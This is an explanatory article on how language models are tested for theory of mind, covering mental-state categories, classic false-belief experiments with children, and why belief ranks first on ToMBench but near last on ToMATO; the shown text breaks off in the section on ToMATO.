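# Uneven accuracy across mental-state categories in language models: belief questions and the measurement of balance

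## Mental-state categories and how language models are tested on them

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, wishes and feelings, to oneself and others, and to use them to explain or predict what people do. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, in a paper on whether chimpanzees have this ability, and psychologists have since built hundreds of tests of it for children. Computer scientists now use similar tests on language models. They give the model a short story or conversation and ask what a character believes, knows, wants, intends or feels. Researchers group the questions by the kind of mental state involved, called the mental-state category, and report a score for each category.

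Those scores are uneven, and the pattern depends on the test. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, ran nine language models on three benchmarks. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B got 84.6% of the belief questions right on ToMBench, where belief was its best category out of six, but 68.5% on ToMATO, where belief was its worst out of five. OpenAI's GPT-4o showed a similar pattern, with 90.9% on ToMBench, where belief ranked first, and 80.5% on ToMATO, where belief tied with intention for last. The models were the same on both benchmarks, but the questions differed, and so did the test-makers' idea of what counts as a belief question.

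### The seven categories

The usual list of categories comes from child psychology. Beaudoin, Leblanc and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children*, reviewed 830 studies that included children under six and found 220 distinct tests. They sorted the tests by what a child has to understand to pass, which gave seven categories containing 39 narrower abilities, and named the scheme Abilities in Theory of Mind Space (ATOMS). Ma, Sansom and colleagues (2023), in *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind*, recommended ATOMS for language models, partly because tests for small children have simple set-ups that are fairly easy to adapt to a text program. *OmniToM* (2026), a benchmark in which models extract and label the beliefs in a story, still bases its labels on ATOMS.

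An invented story makes the categories easier to tell apart:

> Ann, Bob and Carla share a house. Ann puts the shed key in a blue tin while the other two watch, then leaves for work. Bob wants the tin for his biscuits, so he moves the key to a drawer. Carla sees him do it from the hallway. Bob does not notice her.

| Category | Subject of the question | Example question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
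| Belief | What a character takes to be true | Where does Ann think the key is? | In the tin |
| Knowledge | Whether a character has learned a fact | Does Ann know that Bob moved the key? | No |
| Percept | What a character sees or hears | Who watched Bob move the key? | Carla |
| Desire | What a character wants | What would Bob like to have? | A tin for his biscuits |
| Intention | The aim behind an action | Did Bob move the key to empty the tin, or to keep Ann out of the shed? | To empty the tin |
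| Emotion | What a character feels | How will Ann feel when she opens the tin and finds biscuits? | Puzzled, perhaps annoyed |
| Non-literal communication | What a speaker means beyond the literal words | Ann opens the tin and says, "Lovely, I'll unlock the shed with a biscuit." What does she mean? | That she is annoyed about the key |

Some of these categories differ only slightly. Desire and intention differ in commitment. If Bob wanted the tin for weeks but did nothing about it, he would have the desire without the intention. Unlike the other categories, non-literal communication, such as sarcasm, is not a mental state. It is included because understanding it requires working out what the speaker has in mind.

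Beaudoin and colleagues sorted the tests into the ATOMS categories by reading them and judging what they had in common. They did not check whether belief and desire draw on separate abilities, or whether a child who passes one belief test tends to pass the rest. Where a test touched several categories, they filed it under the one that seemed to fit best. In one such test, a character is happy to see a can of her favourite drink, unaware that it now holds something she dislikes. Her emotion depends on both her desire for the drink and her belief about the can, but they filed the test under belief. A low score in an ATOMS category is therefore a low score on questions they judged to be alike, and it may or may not point to a single missing ability.

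Text benchmarks rarely use all seven categories. *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) drops percept because it requires visual cues, leaving six. *ToMATO* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025) drops percept and non-literal communication, leaving five. Ranks such as "first out of six" and "last out of five" therefore refer to different sets of categories.

### Belief and knowledge

Belief and knowledge are the easiest pair to confuse. The basic difference is that nobody can know something false. Once Bob has moved the key, "Ann thinks the key is in the tin" is true and "Ann knows the key is in the tin" is false. Ma and colleagues mention that philosophers have long argued over what else knowledge requires, but the children's tests mostly avoid that argument. They cover whether a character lacks some fact and how seeing, hearing or being told leads to knowing.

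Belief questions therefore take an extra step to answer. To say whether Ann knows that Bob moved the key, it is enough to notice that she had left and that nobody told her. Saying where she *thinks* the key is also requires working out what she believes instead, which is that the key is still where she last saw it. Ignorance alone does not determine a belief. A plumber who visits in the afternoon, for example, does not know where the shed key is either, but he has no belief about it that could be wrong.

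### Who saw what, and who thinks what about whom

Information access means which characters saw, heard or were told a given fact. In the story above, all three housemates have access to the fact that Ann put the key in the tin. Only Bob and Carla have access to the move, and only Carla has access to the fact that she was watching. The answers to most belief questions about the story follow from these three facts.

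Ann's belief about the key is a false belief because it differs from what is true in the story, while Carla's is a true belief. Test-makers usually produce the two by changing who is in the room. *Perceptions to Beliefs* (2024) describes the standard method, in which every character observes everything in the true-belief version, while in the false-belief version one character leaves and another moves the object. This method comes from the classic false-belief experiments with children.

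Some benchmarks set their belief questions in a conversation instead of a room. In FANToM (2023), characters join and leave a group discussion and miss whatever the others talk about while they are away. FANToM also has separate questions about access ("Who knows about this information?"), so a researcher can see whether a model that gets a belief wrong had also lost track of who was present. In ToMATO, both speakers hear the whole conversation, but neither can see the other's private thoughts, or the goal and personality that the researchers assigned to the other. Nobody leaves the conversation, so a model cannot answer the questions by tracking who was present.

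A question's order is the number of beliefs nested in it. "Where is the key?" is order zero because it is about reality. "Where does Ann think the key is?" is first-order, and "Where does Bob think that Carla thinks the key is?" is second-order. The answer to the last question is the tin, because Bob did not notice Carla in the hallway and so assumes she still believes what she saw earlier. Bob is right about where the key is but wrong about where Carla thinks it is. A model can track a first-order belief correctly and still get a second-order one wrong. *OmniToM* opens with an example in which a model correctly tracks Bob's belief about a ball but misrepresents his belief about Alice's belief. Hi-ToM, the third benchmark that Gong and colleagues used, covers orders zero to four.

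For a long time, second-order questions were nearly always about beliefs about beliefs. Shinoda and colleagues extended them to all five mental-state categories in ToMATO, so that "Bob thinks that Alice feels relieved" is a second-order emotion. If Alice in fact feels frustrated, Bob has a false belief about an emotion. Every second-order question in ToMATO therefore involves an outer belief but is classified by the inner state, such as emotion or desire, which makes the categories harder to compare. In ToMBench, by contrast, "second-order beliefs" is one of the abilities within the belief category.

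### From a question to a score

*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) lists several formats for benchmarks of this kind, including multiple choice, true-or-false, short answers and longer free text. ToMBench and ToMATO both use multiple choice. Each item has a story or conversation, a question and a set of options, one of which is correct. The model picks an option, and a program can check it against the answer key without human judges.

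Chen and colleagues wrote 2,860 questions by hand, using everyday scenes inspired by social media posts. A second team member answered each question, and the pair revised any they disagreed on. Shinoda and colleagues had a language model do most of the writing. Two instances of Llama 3 play characters in a conversation, and before each line the speaker writes down a private thought. The researchers make the thought begin with "I think", "I know", "I want", "I will" or "I feel", or, for second-order states, with a phrase such as "I think that she feels". That thought becomes the correct answer to a question about that moment, and three thoughts the same character had at other moments serve as the wrong options. Human annotators and another model then removed bad items, leaving about 5,400 questions.

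**Chance level** is the average score from blind guessing, which is 25% with four options and 50% with two. ToMATO questions always have four options. ToMBench has four for explanatory questions and two for yes-or-no questions, so its chance level can vary by category. Suppose a category has 60 four-option questions and 40 yes-or-no questions. Guessing would get about 15 of the first and 20 of the second right, or 35% overall. A score of 60% is therefore less impressive there than in a category with only four-option questions. Models did fairly well on ToMBench's questions about faux pas (social blunders), which Chen and colleagues attribute partly to the number of yes-or-no questions among them. The 560 faux pas questions make up most of the 748 in the non-literal communication category.

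Chance is also a fairly low baseline. A simple program by Shinoda and colleagues scored 36.8% on ToMATO by picking the option that shares the most words with the question, without any understanding of mental states.

Test-makers label each question with a category, and those labels deserve more suspicion than they usually get. In one ToMBench story, a boy receives a bicycle for his birthday and is disappointed when he ought to be happy. The question is why, and the correct answer is that he was hoping for a computer. Most readers would call that a question about desire, or possibly emotion. Chen and colleagues classify it as belief because ATOMS has a belief ability that covers broken expectations.

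The knowledge label is just as inconsistent across benchmarks. In ToMBench, 200 of the 290 knowledge questions come from a task about words like "some" and "almost", where the reader has to estimate, for instance, how many of five letters contain a cheque, and part of the difficulty is arithmetic. In ToMATO, a knowledge question is one whose answer began with "I know". The two sets of questions have little in common beyond the label, and the belief label probably has some of the same problem. *Jev-ToM* (2026), a more recent benchmark paper, notes more generally that theory-of-mind tests differ in the evidence a character has and in the reasoning a model has to do.

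**Category accuracy** is the share of questions with a given label that the model answers correctly. If a benchmark has 80 belief questions and the model gets 72 right, its category accuracy for belief is 90%. A model's category profile is the full list of its category accuracies on one benchmark.

There are two common ways to boil a profile down to one number. The question-weighted average is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions, so that large categories count for more. The macro-average is the plain mean of the category accuracies, so that every category counts equally. With $K$ categories, where category $k$ has $n_k$ questions and accuracy $a_k$:

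$$\text{question-weighted} = \frac{\sum_k n_k a_k}{\sum_k n_k} \qquad \text{macro} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k a_k$$

Here are two invented models on an invented benchmark that consists mostly of belief questions:

| | Questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 80 | 90% | 70% |
| Desire | 10 | 50% | 80% |
| Emotion | 10 | 40% | 90% |
| Question-weighted average | 100 | 81% | 73% |
| Macro-average | | 60% | 80% |

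Model A comes out ahead on the first average and far behind on the second. Both averages are valid. The first better predicts how a model will do on more questions in the same mix, while the second keeps one large category from outweighing the others.

ToMBench also has more belief questions than desire questions (882 against 180), though the imbalance is smaller than in the invented benchmark. Chen and colleagues report a macro-average across its six categories. The overall ToMBench scores in Gong and colleagues appear to be averages weighted by the number of questions in each category. They report 75.4% for Qwen3-32B, which matches the weighted average exactly, while the macro-average is 71.5%. This gap of nearly four points comes only from the averaging method, but a reader comparing overall scores across the two papers could easily mistake it for a difference between models. The choice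 hardly matters on ToMATO, where Qwen3-32B has an overall score of 73.2% and a macro-average of 73.3%.

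## The false-belief test and why belief became the standard question

Belief became the standard question because of an argument about a chimpanzee. Premack and Woodruff (1978) showed a chimpanzee named Sarah videotapes of a person struggling with a problem, such as an unplugged heater, and let her choose among photographs, one of which showed the solution. She mostly chose the right one, and Premack and Woodruff took this as a sign that she understood what the person wanted. In replies printed alongside the paper, the philosophers Daniel Dennett, Jonathan Bennett and Gilbert Harman each suggested a stricter test based on much the same idea, that the animal should have to predict what someone will do when that person has missed something the animal saw.

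### Reading a mind and reading the world

Suppose that, in the shed-key story, Ann had stayed at home and watched Bob move the key to the drawer. She would look for it in the drawer, and someone with no notion of beliefs could predict this, because that is where the key is. When a person is right about the world, correctly predicting what they will do doesn't show that the predictor thought about their mind at all. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task as a test*, credit this point to Dennett (1978), in *Beliefs about Beliefs*, among others. In the original story, Ann had left for work and still believes the key is in the tin, so the answer shows whether the predictor used her belief or the key's actual location.

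A false belief makes the answer easy to score because Ann will go to one specific wrong place, whereas ignorance would leave open where she goes.

Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, was more cautious about what a single success would prove. A chimpanzee could in principle predict people from rules about their behaviour, such as "people go back to where they last put things". He proposed varying what the person has seen, for example by turning a key while he is looking away or sneaking a box out from behind a screen. With more variations, the behavioural rules become absurdly complicated, while "he thinks it's still there" stays simple. On this view, the evidence comes from the whole set of variations, and a single story provides very little of it.

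Bennett also pointed out that actions reveal what someone believes only if we assume something about what they want. Ann's walk to the tin shows where she thinks the key is only if she wants the key. Every question of the form "Where will she look?" therefore involves a desire, even when a benchmark classifies it as a belief question.

Dennett also wanted researchers to look for spontaneous reactions, such as laughter at a puppet's mistake, because he thought that answers to verbal questions would be impossible to interpret. According to Neurodiving's *An Intellectualist Fossil*, the notes to a podcast interview with him, he got the idea from a puppet show he watched in 1964. Psychologists mostly ignored this condition, and nearly all the tests that followed asked verbal questions, as do text benchmarks for language models.

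### Four stories for children

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the argument into a test for children in 1983. In their best-known story, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. Maxi comes back, and the child being tested has to say where he will look for the chocolate (retold in Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001, *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*).

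Wimmer and Perner (1983), in *Beliefs about beliefs*, gave two such stories to children aged three to nine. None of the three-year-olds pointed to the right place in both, compared with 57% of children between four and six and 86% of those between six and nine. When the young children were wrong, they tended to say that Maxi would look in the drawer, where the chocolate really was, which is the answer Dennett's argument predicts from someone who ignores what Maxi believes.

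The **Sally–Anne test**, which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith published in 1985, is a shorter version with dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk, and Anne moves it to her own box. The question is where Sally will look for the marble when she returns. The researchers gave the test to 61 children:

| Group | Average age | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Children without a diagnosis | About 4½ | 23 of 27 (85%) |
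| Children with Down syndrome | About 11 | 12 of 14 (86%) |
| Autistic children | About 12 | 4 of 20 (20%) |

They also asked **control questions** to check that each child had followed the story: which doll was which, where the marble really was, and where it had been at first. All the children got these right. The sixteen autistic children who failed therefore knew both locations, so losing track of the marble can't explain why they gave the wrong one for Sally. The finding made the test famous well beyond developmental psychology, and researchers soon treated it as a measure of theory of mind in general.

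The **unexpected-contents test**, which Perner, Susan Leekam and Wimmer published in 1987, uses a misleading container instead of a moved object. The experimenter shows a child a tube of Smarties, a brand of sweets, and asks what is inside. The child says sweets, but the tube turns out to hold a pencil. The experimenter then asks what a friend who hasn't looked inside will think is in it, and many three-year-olds say a pencil. Researchers can also ask what the child thought was in the tube before it was opened. Young children often say a pencil again, although they said "sweets" aloud a minute earlier.

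Premack and Woodruff had set aside nested cases such as "Mary knows that John thinks he will win", remarking that people get uncomfortable after about four steps. Perner and Wimmer (1985), in *John thinks that Mary thinks that…*, tested two steps with children aged five to ten. In their story, John and Mary see an ice-cream van in the park. The van moves, and each learns of this separately, without knowing that the other has heard. The children were asked where John thinks Mary will go for ice cream. The correct answer is the park, because John doesn't know that Mary has heard about the move. Both characters know where the van is, so a child who considers only what each believes about the van will answer wrongly. Under the most helpful conditions, children answered correctly at about six or seven, two or three years later than most pass the Maxi story.

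### What 178 studies add up to

By the late 1990s the results looked contradictory. Some researchers had found three-year-olds who passed, and others doubted that age mattered much. Wellman and colleagues pooled 178 studies from 77 reports, covering more than 4,000 children, and measured the proportion of correct answers in each test condition. For the main analysis they kept only conditions in which more than 80% of the children passed the control questions and few dropped out. The average on the control questions in these conditions was 98%.

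Age turned out to matter a great deal. For questions about someone else's false belief, this line fits the proportion correct, $p$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -3.96 + 0.09 \times \text{age in months}$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. It is zero at 44 months, when right and wrong answers are equally likely. At 30 months, the youngest age in the data, about four in five answers are wrong, and at 56 months about three in four are right. Nearly all the tests offered two options, so a child who didn't understand the question and guessed would score near 50%. Children up to about 41 months scored reliably below that, so they were probably following a consistent wrong rule.

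Several changes to the test made no measurable difference to how well children did. Their performance was similar whether the experimenter asked where Maxi will look, what he thinks or what he will say, and whether the test used a moved object or a misleading box. They also did no better with real people than with dolls, or when asked about their own past beliefs rather than other people's.

Other changes did help. Each row below starts from children who would otherwise score 50%:

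| Change to the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Someone moves the object to trick the character | 66% |
| The child helps to move the object | 66% |
| The story states or pictures the character's belief | 66% |
| The object is gone by the time of the question | 68% |

These aids raised scores about equally for younger and older children, so the difference between ages remained. Even with the most helpful combination of aids, children did not score reliably above chance before about 40 months. Wellman and colleagues concluded that the change with age reflects a real change in how children understand belief.

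In their combined model, a deceptive motive multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.10, an absent object by 2.63 and a stated belief by 1.80. Together they multiply the odds by about ten, while a year of age multiplies them by 3.32. The difference between the least and most helpful versions of the same false-belief question is therefore equivalent to nearly two years of a small child's development. If the set-up matters that much for children, it is not very surprising that the rank of belief in language models changes from one benchmark to the next.

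Scores also varied by country. At the age when American children scored 50%, Australian children scored 69% and Japanese children 40%. The upward trend with age was the same in every country.

### Where false belief falls on the scale

All of this concerns how hard false belief is for children of different ages. To say that it is harder than desire or knowledge, someone has to give the same children all the tasks. Henry Wellman and David Liu did so in 2004, with 75 children aged about three to six and a half, and arranged five of their tasks into a scale:

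| Position | Task | Situation | Question | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diverse desires | The child prefers a biscuit, but Mr Jones likes carrots | Which snack will he choose? | Desire |
| 2 | Diverse beliefs | The child guesses that a lost cat is in the bushes, but Linda thinks it is in the garage; nobody says who is right | Where will Linda look? | Belief |
| 3 | Knowledge access | The child sees a toy dog in a drawer; Polly has never looked inside | Does Polly know what is in the drawer? | Knowledge |
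| 4 | False belief | The child finds a toy pig in a plaster box; Peter has never looked inside | What does Peter think is in the box? | Belief |
| 5 | Hidden emotion | Matt is upset by a joke but doesn't want the others to notice | How does he feel, and how does he try to look? | Emotion |

A child who passed one task had usually passed the ones before it. Pass rates fell from 95% on the first task to 32% on the last. False belief was fourth of the five tasks, at 59%, after knowledge access at 73%.

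This order is the main source of the expectation that belief questions are hard. It shows that false belief is harder for young children than knowledge or desire, but not that belief is the hardest category. The hardest task on the scale is about emotion, and the other belief task, diverse beliefs, was the second easiest, with a pass rate of 84%. A benchmark that put both belief tasks under one label would report about 72% for belief, a point or so below knowledge and far above emotion.

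The order is not quite universal either. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that children in China, Japan and Singapore pass knowledge access before diverse beliefs, and Cognition and Culture's *Why reading minds is not like reading words* reports the same for Iran. The encyclopedia entry links the swap to the fact that Chinese parents talk to their children more about knowing, while American parents talk more about thinking. False belief comes fourth in both orders.

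### Does the test measure theory of mind?

Bloom and German argued that psychologists should stop using the false-belief task as the test of theory of mind. The first of their two reasons was that the task demands a lot besides theory of mind. A child has to follow two characters, notice that Sally could not have seen the switch, and remember both places. The child also has to understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, which could easily be mistaken for where she *should* look.

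Bloom and German acknowledge that easier versions of the test lower the passing age by six months to a year, and a defender of the test can reply that children acquire the concept a little earlier than the standard task suggests. Their stronger evidence comes from tasks that don't involve beliefs. In one, a camera takes a picture of a scene, the scene changes, and the child has to say what the picture shows. In another, a marble sits in a box behind a screen, and the child watches someone move a second marble in a copy of the set-up in front of the screen, then has to say where the hidden marble is. Three-year-olds fail both tasks, so they may have trouble setting aside what they can see in general, not just when reasoning about beliefs. Autistic children who fail Sally–Anne tend to pass both, so for them a specific difficulty with belief is more plausible.

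People's own knowledge biases their judgements about what others believe, and this bias doesn't disappear with age. Sommerville, Bernstein and Meltzoff (2013) measured how far people's guesses about where a character would search shifted towards the object's true location. They found a shift at every age they tested, whatever the task's memory and attention demands.

The meta-analysis addresses only part of this objection. Simplified versions of the standard story show the same age trend, so one awkward feature of that story can't explain it. But every version in the meta-analysis still required children to set aside what they knew to be true. If three-year-olds can't do that, pooling more false-belief tests won't show whether they fail for that reason or because they lack a concept of belief.

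Bloom and German's second reason is that children understand a good deal about minds before they pass the false-belief test. In an experiment they describe, two-year-olds watched someone put a toy on a high shelf and then asked a parent for help. The children were more likely to name the toy and gesture towards it if the parent had been out of the room, which takes some grasp of who has seen what. Bloom and German think that passing a false-belief test is informative but that failing one may mean very little.

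Some psychologists put the ability earlier still. Babies tend to stare longer at events they did not expect, and in 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon used this to test 15-month-olds. The infants looked longer when an actor reached for a toy where it really was, which she had no way of knowing, than when she reached where she had last seen it. Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010), in *False-belief understanding in infants*, reviewed a series of such studies and concluded that children can attribute false beliefs in their second year. They attributed the later age found in the standard tests to the direct question those tests ask.

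The replication record is poor. In 2018, Louisa Kulke and colleagues repeated four influential tests of a related kind, in which researchers track where viewers look in anticipation of a character's action. Only one replicated reliably, and it stopped working once they removed confounds. The Open Encyclopedia entry calls infant false belief contentious and reports that most researchers still date theory of mind to the preschool years. This dispute matters less for the scale than it might seem, because benchmarks consist of questions, and children take until about age four to answer questions about false beliefs even if infants do track them.

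More recently, Jonathan Phillips and colleagues challenged the focus on belief. In *Knowledge before Belief* (2021), they argued that people understand knowledge first and can do so without understanding belief. Apes seem to track what others know, while the evidence that they track false beliefs is doubtful. Adults also judge whether someone knows a fact faster than whether that person believes it. If Phillips and colleagues are right, psychologists spent decades studying the less basic of the two states.

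The Western version of the scale fits this proposal awkwardly, because children pass the diverse-beliefs task before the knowledge-access task. But in the diverse-beliefs task the experimenter tells the child what Linda thinks, so the child only has to connect a stated belief with an action. In the knowledge-access and false-belief tasks, the child has to work out Polly's ignorance or Peter's mistake from what each has seen, and children pass the knowledge-access task first.

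### From children to systems trained on text

Several causes affect the order in which children acquire mental-state concepts, and some have no obvious counterpart in a language model. For example, a three-year-old has to remember two hiding places while a doll walks about, whereas a model has the whole story available as text when it answers. An object may also attract less attention, or attract it differently, when it is described in text rather than seen.

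Of the possible causes, language experience ought to matter most for a system trained on text. Deaf children with hearing parents miss much of the everyday talk about what people think and want. According to the Open Encyclopedia entry, they pass the tasks on the scale in the same order as hearing children, but often not until adolescence. Together with the swap in China, Japan and Singapore, this suggests that the talk children hear affects when they pass and, to a smaller degree, in which order. A language model's training text contains far more talk about beliefs than any child hears, including copies of the Maxi and Sally–Anne stories themselves. There is therefore little reason to expect false belief to come fourth for a model, and *CogToM*, a benchmark, reports a partly inverted order. Bloom and German's point that a pass is informative, which they made about toddlers and chimpanzees,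 is weaker for a model because its training text includes these stories.

The logic of the questions carries over to language models better than the ages do. A model that consistently names the object's real location is making the three-year-old's mistake and will score below chance. The link between knowledge questions and belief questions also carries over. If a model answers that Ann thinks the key is in the tin but also that she knows Bob moved the key, it has contradicted itself, and it probably reached the first answer without working out what she saw.

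## Where belief ranks in current benchmarks

Whether language models do better on belief or desire questions depends on the test. Gong and colleagues gave nine models both ToMBench and ToMATO. All nine scored higher on belief than desire in ToMBench, by 4.5 to 24.8 points, but higher on desire in ToMATO, by 4.7 to 10.4 points.

### The same models on two tests

Gong and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, understand people better than ordinary models do. They therefore chose models in matched groups. They grouped OpenAI's GPT-4o with the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, and DeepSeek's V3 with the reasoning model R1. They ran Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B once each with reasoning switched off and once with it on. Their total of nine models counts both Qwen3 models twice, so there are seven distinct models,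 all released in 2024 or 2025.

Where each setting could be adjusted, models ran at temperature zero, which makes them pick the most likely next word each time, and their answers were limited to 2,048 tokens (word pieces). This limit may have cut some of the reasoning short. Hi-ToM, the third benchmark, has no mental-state categories to compare.

The category scores are in an appendix. Here are five of the nine models, all in per cent. Qwen3 ran without reasoning in these rows:

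| Model | Test | Belief | Desire | Emotion | Intention | Knowledge | Non-literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ToMBench | 90.9 | 66.1 | 76.2 | 84.7 | 62.4 | 78.2 |
| | ToMATO | 80.5 | 86.4 | 83.0 | 80.5 | 80.7 | – |
| o3 | ToMBench | 92.3 | 68.9 | 78.6 | 85.6 | 61.7 | 80.3 |
| | ToMATO | 80.1 | 84.8 | 86.5 | 79.5 | 78.6 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | ToMBench | 81.2 | 68.3 | 73.8 | 83.8 | 47.9 | 81.4 |
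| | ToMATO | 76.6 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 77.7 | 75.0 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | ToMBench | 84.6 | 68.9 | 69.5 | 82.4 | 46.2 | 77.5 |
| | ToMATO | 68.5 | 78.2 | 74.9 | 73.5 | 71.4 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | ToMBench | 65.6 | 61.1 | 67.4 | 71.5 | 55.5 | 73.7 |
| | ToMATO | 65.6 | 75.9 | 73.2 | 74.1 | 64.6 | – |

On ToMBench, seven of the nine models scored highest on belief. The exceptions were DeepSeek-V3, which did best on intention, and Qwen3-8B without reasoning, for which belief ranked fourth. All nine scored lowest on knowledge and second lowest on desire.

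On ToMATO, seven models were most accurate on desire and the other two on emotion. The weakest category varied more. Three models were least accurate on belief (both versions of Qwen3-32B, and Qwen3-8B with reasoning), and GPT-4o's lowest score was a tie between belief and intention. Four models were least accurate on knowledge, and o4-mini was least accurate on intention.

Some of these last places mean very little. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B scored 67.9% on belief and 68.0% on knowledge. ToMATO has about 5,400 questions, so an even split would put roughly 1,100 in each category, and chance could move a score by two or three points either way. It is safer to say that belief and knowledge are both near the bottom of ToMATO, with intention close by for OpenAI's models. The gap between belief and desire is harder to attribute to chance, because it goes in the same direction for all nine models.

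ToMBench has only 180 desire questions, so a desire score has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. On a new set of questions, GPT-4o's desire and knowledge scores could easily change order, but neither could plausibly reach its belief score.

Belief was GPT-4o's highest-scoring category on ToMBench but not on ToMATO, largely because the categories that had ranked below it became easier. GPT-4o's belief score was 10 points lower on ToMATO, while its desire score was 20 points higher and its knowledge score 18 points higher.

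Gong and colleagues discuss the categories mostly from the ToMBench results and add that ToMATO supports their findings. ToMATO does support the general finding that scores differ between categories, but it doesn't support the ranking. The ToMBench scores suggest that belief is a strength of these models and desire a weakness, but neither is true on ToMATO.

### What goes into ToMBench's categories

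Chen and colleagues wrote 2,470 questions in the style of eight published psychological tests and assigned each type of question to one ability from ATOMS, the classification of children's tests. The eight tests covered only 19 of the 31 abilities they wanted, so they wrote another 390 questions for the rest. All the belief questions are in the first batch, while three of the four knowledge abilities are tested only in the second. The team wrote the questions in Chinese, had GPT-4 translate them into English and checked the translations by hand.

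Most of the belief questions follow the Maxi pattern, in which an object is moved, or the Smarties pattern, in which a container is misleading. There are fifty stories of each kind with six questions per story, which makes 600 of the 882 belief questions. In one story, Li Lei and Han Meimei find a sweatshirt in a cabinet. Han Meimei leaves the room, and Li Lei moves the sweatshirt to a handbag. One question is where Li Lei thinks Han Meimei will look for the sweatshirt. Another is where the sweatshirt is now. Chen and colleagues label both as false-belief questions, although a reader can answer the second without thinking about anyone's beliefs. The sample story about a container has a similar question. If all hundred stories have one, these questions make up about a ninth of the belief category.

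The other 282 belief questions are more varied. Forty are about things that look or sound like something else. In another 142, the reader has to work out a belief from what a character saw or did, or work out what the character saw or did from a belief. In one example, Sanming is competing with a colleague for a promotion, and from a distance he sees their supervisor quietly hand the colleague a document and pat him on the back. The reader is asked what Sanming thinks, and the correct answer is that he reconsiders his chances. The last 100 are about broken expectations, such as the boy who is disappointed by his birthday bicycle.

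Chen and colleagues published scores for every ability, so the highest- and lowest-ranked categories can be broken down by ability. The model scores here are for the November 2023 version of GPT-4, answering in English. The human scores come from 20 graduate students who took the Chinese version.

| Category | Ability | Questions | GPT-4 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | False belief about a location | 200 | 91.0% | 97.0% |
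| Belief | Second-order belief | 200 | 91.0% | 81.0% |
| Belief | False belief about identity | 40 | 90.0% | 100% |
| Belief | False belief about contents | 200 | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Belief | Beliefs behind actions and emotions | 142 | 78.2% | 94.4% |
| Belief | Broken expectations | 100 | 64.0% | 81.0% |
| Knowledge | Knowing through seeing | 40 | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| Knowledge | Knowing through being told | 200 | 49.0% | 75.5% |
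| Knowledge | Attention to what is new | 20 | 40.0% | 65.0% |
| Knowledge | Pretend play | 30 | 26.7% | 93.3% |

Within the belief category, GPT-4's scores range from 64% to 91%. This 27-point spread is about twice the gap between its overall scores for belief (82.8%) and desire (69.7%).

The knowledge category is even more mixed. Its questions about seeing and knowing are the most similar to belief questions. In one example, Li Lei leaves the hall, Xiaoli moves a vest from a cabinet to a box, and the question is whether Li Lei knows where the vest is now. GPT-4 got 92.5% of these questions right, almost as many as the students. Its low overall score in the category comes from the other three abilities. "Knowing through being told" consists of scalar implicature questions, such as estimates about cheques in envelopes.

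GPT-4 got 8 of the 30 pretend-play questions right, and an earlier version of GPT-4 got one. In one item, a robot called Tara lives in an underwater city and has never come across birds or anything else that flies. It swings its arms gracefully up and down, and the reader has to say what it is imitating. The options include an eagle, a butterfly and a bat, but Tara can't imitate something it doesn't know exists, so the answer is a fish moving its fins.

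Knowledge ranks last for all nine models in Gong and colleagues, but if newer models have a similar pattern, that ranking is weak evidence about whether they can tell who knows what. But even without the scalar implicature questions, GPT-4 would score only 59% on the remaining 90 knowledge questions, because of those on pretend play and attention.

The desire category has a comparable problem, because 100 of its 180 questions are about persuasion, which tests judgement about tactics at least as much as an understanding of what someone wants. In the published sample, a six-year-old wants to go to the amusement park, her father objects to the noise, and the task is to choose how she persuades him. She could look up what the park does about noise, say how long it has been since her last visit, suggest somewhere else, or propose going early when it is quieter, all of which are sensible. The students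 agreed with the answer key on only about 72% of the persuasion questions, and desire was their lowest category overall.

The two papers calculate category scores slightly differently, which affects comparisons between them. Chen and colleagues average the abilities within a category, so scalar implicature counts for a quarter of the knowledge score. Gong and colleagues appear to weight every question equally, since all nine of their knowledge scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 290. Scalar implicature would then make up 69% of the category. The choice of method matters little for GPT-4. Its knowledge score is 52.1% either way, and its belief score rises from 82.8% to 83.9% when every question counts equally.

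### How belief rose to first place on ToMBench

Belief has not always ranked first on ToMBench. In Chen and colleagues' 2024 paper, the ten models tested averaged 58.0% on belief in English, fourth of the six categories. They scored highest on non-literal communication (61.9%) and lowest on knowledge (34.0%).

Belief ranked fifth for GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 59.4%, and third for the GPT-4 version in the table, less than two points behind intention. Belief accuracy was 23 points higher for GPT-4, the largest gain of any category, while desire gained nine. When Gong and colleagues tested GPT-4o, belief was well ahead of every other category. The only model they tested where belief ranked in the middle, Qwen3-8B without reasoning, was also the weakest overall. So belief seems to reach first place as models get better, at least on these questions.

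Translating the stories changed the order of GPT-4's scores, even though the mental states in them stayed the same. Belief ranked third in English but first in Chinese, at 84.1%. GPT-4's intention score was 84.7% in English and 77.8% in Chinese.

### ToMATO and the opening words of a thought

Shinoda and colleagues took the situations for their conversations from SOTOPIA, an existing collection of social scenarios. They prescribed the opening words of each private thought, and those words determined the question's category, so a belief question had its label before anyone knew what it would be about.

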